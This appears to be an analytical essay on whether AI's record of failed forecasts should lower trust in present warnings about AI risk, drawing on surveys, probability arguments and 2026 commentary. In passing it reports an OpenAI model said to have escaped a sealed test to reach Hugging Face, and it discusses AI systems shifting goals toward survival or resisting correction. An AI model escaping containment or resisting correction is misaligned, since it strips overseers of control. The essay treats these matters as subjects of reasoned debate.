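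Surveys of experts show something like the founders' habit of predicting AI a comfortable number of years away. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. When she repeated the survey six years later, in 2022, the expected dates for 32 narrower milestones had slipped by a median of three years. Alexander describes this as halfway between a fixed date and a date that always stays the same number of years away.

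This habit led the experts surveyed in 2022 to predict dates that were too late. Nine milestones arrived before the dates they gave, some of them before the survey itself. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander also counts no milestone as late, but none could have been when he wrote in 2023, because the earliest date the experts had given was 2024. The longer-range forecasts have done badly too. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. The wave of AI proofs in 2026 beat both dates.

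Short-range forecasts allow a stricter test because someone can score them. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people on where they expected AI to stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI analysed the results.

| What they forecast | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
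| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

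These forecasters expected very fast progress and were mostly right. Their forecasts were too high for software and public concern, and much too low for cybersecurity and revenue. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their good results on benchmarks do not show that the 2030 date is right, because forecasters who expected AGI later scored about as well as those who expected it earlier.

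Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed an earlier cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, using the 69 of its 111 questions that had been settled. He found no overall lean towards optimism or pessimism. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They did only slightly better than chance, and worse than Metaculus users usually do on questions of this type.

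Some recent forecasts, like the founders', expected progress too soon. The experts of 2016 expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and neither had happened by 2023. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, forecast that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. It still has not, though his forecast was far closer than Simon's.

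So the third premise is partly right. Present forecasters still get no feedback on AGI itself, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. But they have no consistent record of expecting things too soon, so the founders' errors are not a good reason to add years to a present forecast.

### How far five failures should lower a probability

How much the early failures should lower confidence depends heavily on whether they had separate causes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a group of forecasters is either reliable or uninformative, and the two are equally likely. AGI arrives within the period they name 70% of the time if they are reliable and 20% of the time if they are uninformative. The probability of AGI within that period is then the average, 45%.

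Now suppose five of the group's earlier forecasts failed. A reliable group fails 30% of the time, so the chance of five independent failures is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. For an uninformative group, which fails 80% of the time, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The probability that the group is reliable falls from 50% to about 0.7%, and the probability of AGI within the period falls to about 20%.

If all five failures came from one shared error, they count as one failure. The probability of reliability is then 0.3 divided by 1.1, or 27%, and the probability of AGI within the period is about 34%. The founders' record looks closer to this case, since Simon and Minsky both relied on symbolic AI. But Good reasoned differently, so one might count two independent failures, which lowers the probability of AGI to 26%.

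The calculation also assumes that present forecasters belong to the same group as the founders. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that should lower the 45% to about 33%, even after five independent failures.

The probability never falls below 20% in these cases, because 20% is the chance of AGI within the period if the forecast carries no information. That figure has to come from other evidence, and someone whose other evidence suggests 5% or 50% should end up near that number instead. Alexander warns against the common shortcut of reasoning that since nobody knows AGI is near, it must be far away.

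### Seventy years without AGI

One way to set that floor is to ignore the forecasters and count the years in which AGI failed to appear. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It starts from a uniform prior, which means that before any evidence, every chance between 0 and 1 is considered equally likely.

After 70 failures since 1956, the rule gives a 71/72 chance of another failure next year, then 72/73 for the year after. Multiplying these chances over twenty years gives 71/91, because each denominator cancels with the next numerator. On this calculation, the chance of AGI within the next twenty years is 20/91, or about 22%, which is substantial even after an unbroken record of failure.

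The weak point is the uniform prior. Tom Davidson points out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, that it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is more optimistic than even Simon was. These figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* adds that the rule does especially badly when there was already reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

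Davidson would fix this by basing the chance for the first year on other ambitious research projects. He favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300, the same kind of calculation gives 20/389, or about 5%, for the next twenty years.

Under the uniform prior, the chance of AGI within twenty years was 95% in 1956 and has since fallen to 22%. Under Davidson's 1 in 300, it was about 6% in 1956 and has fallen only to 5%. Seventy years of failure should therefore have made anyone who expected quick success much less confident, but should barely change the estimate of someone who expected a long project. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low probability. A very low estimate has to come mainly from a prior belief that AGI is extremely hard, or from evidence that his method leaves out.

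He also tried counting trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so more of the trials fall in the near future, which raises the estimates by a factor of two to four. His central estimate, made in 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out any judgement of how close existing systems were to AGI, so the figure is a starting point, and a forecaster in 2026 has a great deal of evidence to add to it.

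A problem that has gone unsolved for a long time can still be close to a solution. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight, and they took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close. Laplace's rule would then have given about an 8% chance of a proof by 2026, which is not negligible. A proof found with AI came in November 2026, though one example picked with hindsight proves nothing about AGI.

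### "Late, not wrong"

One defence of AI's founders is that they were right about what machines could do and wrong only about when. This is fair when the dispute is about whether machines could ever do something. Simon and Newell said a computer could become world chess champion, and a computer later beat the world champion. People who doubted this was possible were more mistaken than Simon and Newell.

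A forecast that comes true late is still wrong if people rely on it for the date. AI's founders also deserve less credit for their reasoning where the later success came from a different approach, as much of it did with neural networks.

The length of past delays doesn't provide a correction for later forecasts either. The chess milestone was forecast to come within ten years and took forty. The proof of an important theorem was also forecast within ten years and, by the most demanding reading, took nearly seventy. Stretching Simon's twenty years for "any work that a man can do" by the same factors gives dates of about 2040 and 2100, a range too wide to be much use.

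The "not yet" defence makes a forecast untestable if it can excuse every missed date. Good avoided this by attaching a range to his dates, so that each could fail. A forecaster today can do the same by giving probabilities for several dates and stating in advance what would count as success.

The definition matters because it can change enough to make a missed forecast seem to have come true late. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that a "self-driving car" used to mean a family car that could take its owner anywhere without a driver. It now usually means a taxi service. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Whether the forecasts for 2020 have come true late depends on which meaning one uses.

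Sceptics can escape in a similar way, by saying that an apparent achievement is not genuine. Brooks has done more than most to prevent this. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In 2026 he judged that they had held up "pretty well" and were, if anything, "a little too optimistic". But he scores the predictions himself, and he has added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers achievements that look like something he said would take much longer but that he does not consider genuine, often because people are helping behind the scenes.

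One of Brooks's successful predictions was that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023. Large language models fitted it well, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He retired the original prediction tables in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, partly because few dated predictions remained and partly because many things had gone in directions that nobody expected in 2018.

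## Do failed promises make warnings of danger less credible?

Most of the failed forecasts by AI's founders were promises rather than warnings of danger, so they were not false alarms. Some critics nonetheless accuse people in the field of crying wolf, and think its missed dates also discredit the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous.

### What counts as crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy keeps calling for help against a wolf when there is none, until the villagers stop coming. Their distrust is reasonable because the same boy has repeatedly raised the alarm, they have seen each time that there was no wolf, and they have only his word to go on. The case for ignoring an alarm is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. For example, a different boy would deserve a hearing, and villagers who found wolf tracks would not need to rely on anyone's word.

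A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century, and they spent years fixing them. The lack of major failures afterward does not show that the problem was imaginary.

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a real wolf eventually comes. The boy's lies made his warnings worthless as evidence, but they did not change the number of wolves. Once the villagers stopped believing him, they should have judged the danger by whatever else they knew about wolves in the district.

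Simon and Minsky mostly presented their forecasts as good news, so they do not fit the definition. Simon did tell his 1957 audience that people would have to reconsider their role once machines surpassed them, but he was not predicting a catastrophe.

A failed promise can still count against a warning if both depend on the same forecast. Anyone who warned in 1960 that machines would overpower people by 1980 was wrong for the same reason as Simon. But such a warning also includes the claim that such capable machines would be hard to control, and nobody can test that until they exist.

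### Good and Wiener

I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener are harder cases because both raised the problem of control decades ago. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that explosive progress by machines might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and gave no probability for either. In 1965 he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this often leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

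Good begins the same paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He was urging people to build it, with a warning attached. The dates he gave have passed, but no ultraintelligent machine has been built, so nobody has been able to check whether one would be docile.

Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an essay for *The New York Times* that compared machines to the genies of fable, which grant a wish exactly as worded. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) applied the idea to war. If the rules for victory in a war game did not match what a country wanted, a machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points.

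Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents Wiener as a prophet whose predictions failed. That description fits his warnings about jobs. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. An old press report reposted by Afflictor gives his rough estimate that the new tools would take 10 or 20 years to mature. Factories still employ people to do repetitive work, so his warning was at least badly premature.

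His warning about control differed because it made the danger depend on machines becoming more capable. Freethink notes that he began by granting that Samuel Butler's 1860s predictions of machine rule had not come true, then argued that machines had since advanced a great deal. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". His reply is less reassuring now that AI has proved theorems nobody had proved before.

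### Geist's case against Bostrom

The historian Edward Moore Geist used the history of early AI to argue against a modern warning by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His article *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bostrom thought that a machine able to improve itself might go from human-level to overwhelming intelligence within days or even minutes, and then pursue goals that people could no longer change.

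Geist argues that Bostrom repeats Simon's mistake. Simon and Newell hoped that a few powerful methods of inference would make machines smarter than people, and they wrote a program called the General Problem Solver to apply them. It could in principle solve any fully specified problem, but most practical problems are hard because nobody has fully specified them. Like Lighthill, Geist concluded that programs owed their power mainly to knowledge. Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent just by refining its own reasoning, and would also have to learn about the world through slow research with many failures.

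Geist's best example is EURISKO, a program by Doug Lenat that could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for discovering rules. In 1981 it won a national war-game tournament with a fleet that experienced players had laughed at, and it won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But most of its original ideas were stupid, and Lenat had to discard them. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. He also had to limit its ability to modify itself, because some of the changes damaged it.

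This is a much better argument than pointing to missed dates, because it identifies an assumption that Simon and Bostrom might share. But parts of it are now out of date. Geist wrote that neural networks could not yet reason the way EURISKO did, but such networks now prove important theorems. He also cited mathematical results that resemble Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, but those results describe the worst case and do not show that progress must stall near the human level.

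Geist saw no technical barrier to human-level AI. He also inferred from EURISKO that a machine able to invent new concepts would probably change its own goals, perhaps towards survival and reproduction. He meant this as an objection to Bostrom's plan for keeping AI friendly, but if he is right, it is a reason to worry more about control.

### The columns of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Many columnists responded that they had heard similar warnings before, though few of their examples came from early AI.

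The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, takes his examples from war and international politics. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. The Cold War ended without one. Mueller also cites a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. That is an awkward example of a false alarm, because the next war killed tens of millions of people, although the armies hardly used the chemical weapons that had inspired the warning.

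Mueller's examples show that eminent people can be far too sure of disaster. But the people he quotes are not those now warning about AI, and they warned of different dangers. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, comes closer to the fable by focusing on the technology industry. He cites Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars within ten years. These are again promises, and none is about AI. Jones also complains that past warnings about AI and jobs did not come true, yet he accepts that AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

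The summary above science writer Philip Ball's column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), states that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. But one that he mocks, Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, has not yet reached its deadline. Ball more usefully objects that journalists did not ask how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, a figure that seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

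Ball was equally unimpressed by Coxon's answer when CNN asked how extinction might happen. Coxon pointed to an OpenAI model that had escaped from a sealed test and reached Hugging Face, an outside data platform. Melanie Mitchell objected that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The episode is poor evidence for a 10% chance of extinction, but outsiders can investigate it, as Mitchell did, instead of relying only on Coxon's word.

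### Who gains from an alarm

Promises and warnings may both help the people who sell AI, because a machine that could do anyone's job and a machine that could kill everyone both sound powerful. Ball suggests that alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship", though he believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas help the industry attract investment. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, makes the same accusation, and Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, thinks everyone who tells the apocalyptic story is selling something.

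If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A commercial motive is a reason to ignore the company's word and look at other evidence.

Companies do not always have a motive to raise alarm. In 1960 Samuel, who worked at IBM, told the public not to worry, while Wiener, a professor, raised the fears. To sell electricity in the 1880s, Thomas Edison frightened people about alternating current, his competitor's system. A company that frightens people about its own product takes a greater risk, because it invites regulation. Jones suspects that large AI companies may want regulation anyway, because the cost would hold back their rivals.

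Some of the people warning of danger have also left the companies. Coxon resigned, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is not persuaded. He thinks the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that its members now believe it. People can still hold that belief after they leave, so resigning is good evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right.

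The motives behind warnings from people who still run AI companies are harder to judge. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed and then published a plan to keep building. Amodei may sincerely believe that it is safer for his company to build AI than to leave it to others, but someone who only wanted to sell AI could say the same. Bostrom, Good and Wiener did not run companies that sold AI, so commercial motives do little to explain their worries.

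### What it means when nothing happens

In 2024, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed a thread that compared fear of AI with old fears about coffee. He replied that one mistaken worry is almost no evidence about another. People also worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol, which did great harm. Anyone who uses a list of false alarms to dismiss a new warning has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so.

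He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That story does not show that superintelligence is possible, just as the coffee story does not show that AI is safe.

This reply works well against Mueller's list but does little to answer Geist, who argued that Simon and Bostrom would be wrong for the same reason. The reply also works against a column in Scientific American that cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the rate would be zero however great the danger.

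Alexander's other reply, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, is about repeated warnings. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because it may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill, so the safe doses did not prove the warnings wrong.

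How much credibility someone should lose when a disaster they warned of doesn't happen depends on how likely they said it was. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Under the first, each step carries a 2% risk of disaster, and under the second there is no risk. The probability of three safe steps is 0.98³, or about 0.941, under the first theory and 1 under the second. After three safe steps, the first theory's probability therefore falls only from 50% to 0.941 divided by 1.941, or about 48.5%.

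Now suppose that the warner claimed a 90% risk at each step. If that were right, the probability of three safe steps would be 0.1³, or 0.001. Someone who began by giving both theories equal weight would then lower the chance that the warner is right from 50% to about 0.1%, and their estimate of the risk at the next step from 45% to 0.09%. Morgenthau's warning was similarly confident, and the decades that have passed without the disaster he predicted have rightly discredited it.

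Hubinger's 10% is much closer to the cautious kind. Mueller jokes that if everyone is still alive in ten years, the alarmists will claim to have been "90 percent right". He has a point, because a safe decade would hardly count against a 10% estimate, and whoever gave it could repeat it for the next decade. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) puts Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Survival would hardly count against those estimates either. Someone who initially thought a one-in-three risk and no risk equally likely should still give Alexander's higher figure a 40% chance of being right if humanity survived.

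Evidence can count against such a warning, but far too slowly to be useful. In the 2% example, the warner's share would fall below 10% only after 109 safe steps, and a warner who is free to decide what counts as a step can delay that further. A better test is to ask what the warner expects to see before any catastrophe, such as models that resist correction in realistic tests, and check whether it happens.

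Alexander's drug example also assumes that the danger rises with each step. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but it is not obvious that AI becomes lethal to humanity at some level of ability. Alexander recognises this limit in his example of "Penny Panic", who warns before every election that the Republicans will end democracy. He agrees that people should stop listening to her if she keeps giving high probabilities, because there is no reason to think the risk must rise from one election to the next. He thinks AI is different because he would be surprised if it still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. This is a good argument for expecting some serious danger, but it does not establish that the risk of extinction is rising, which is what Geist disputes.

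### Looking for false alarms about AI

The accusation of crying wolf would be much stronger if people had repeatedly predicted an AI catastrophe by a certain date and been wrong. One writer who takes AI risk seriously asked on Twitter for specific examples, and none of the replies contained one that met the writer's standard.

The replies did include some examples of bad judgement. In 2023 the non-profit The Future Society put models trained with as few as 10²³ operations in a category that could threaten human existence if seriously misaligned, although companies had already released models of that size. Another reply said the protest group StopAI had claimed that any model above that size risked causing extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not verify this. People also often cite OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, but the company was worried about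 misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them were probably sympathetic to the writer, and the writer decided what counted. A lack of false predictions can also mean that the warnings were too vague to be proved wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, has repeatedly refused to give dates. The search does suggest that critics should name the failed predictions they have in mind. The writer also conceded that the accusation would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years.

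### Being right about progress

The journalist Dylan Matthews argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that the record is a reason for more trust. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. He was dismayed that so many of them talked about AI and wrote an article criticising them. He now thinks he was wrong and trusts the people who were worried about AI then "much, much more".

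Matthews's evidence is mostly about AI progress. The people he cites expected AI to improve quickly and become hugely important when few institutions did. Some have also made good short-term forecasts. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and actual investment is on track to reach $650 to $700 billion. Matthews is not a neutral judge, because he now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long been concerned with AI risk. He also acknowledges that this sort of speculation has gone badly wrong before, among the futurists known as the Extropians.

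A correct forecast of AI progress supports only part of a warning about AI risk. Suppose someone in 2015 thought there was a 30% chance that machines far more capable than people would be built this century, and a 20% chance that such machines, if built, would cause a catastrophe. Their estimate of the total risk was 6%. If later progress raises the 30% to 90%, the total rises to 18%, but that progress is not evidence about the 20%. Many of the people building AI also expected rapid progress, and some of them expect it to go well, so having forecast progress correctly does not show who is right about the danger.

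If forecasting AI progress well does not show that a person understands the danger, then the founders' bad forecasts do not show that someone else has misjudged it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Even a large loss of trust in warnings may not change what people should do. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the probability of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability without the precaution is 10%, the precaution reduces the expected loss by 50 units. If distrust of the warnings lowers that estimate to 1%, the reduction is 5 units, which is still more than the precaution costs. The precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.2%.

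So someone who cuts an estimate from 10% to 1% because of AI's history of failed forecasts should still take this precaution. But the cut matters for more expensive measures. A measure that had the same effect but cost 20 units would be worth taking at 10% but not at 1%. A sceptic could reasonably support safety tests for new models and oppose a long halt to all AI research.

One objection is that large enough stakes would justify any precaution, however unlikely the harm. If the harm were a billion units instead of 1,000, the same precaution would be worth taking at a probability of two in a billion, and anyone could demand money by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascalian reasoning, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. Alexander concedes on Astral Codex Ten that nobody has a good theory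 of where ordinary caution ends and Pascalian reasoning begins.

Part of the answer is that the probability of disaster and the estimate that the precaution halves the risk both need their own evidence. Describing a disaster as larger does not make it more likely, and without evidence it is just as easy to imagine that the precaution itself would cause one. For AI, some of that evidence can come from experiments on whether models try to get around restrictions, whether they still do so with proper safeguards in place, and whether a proposed safety measure stops them.
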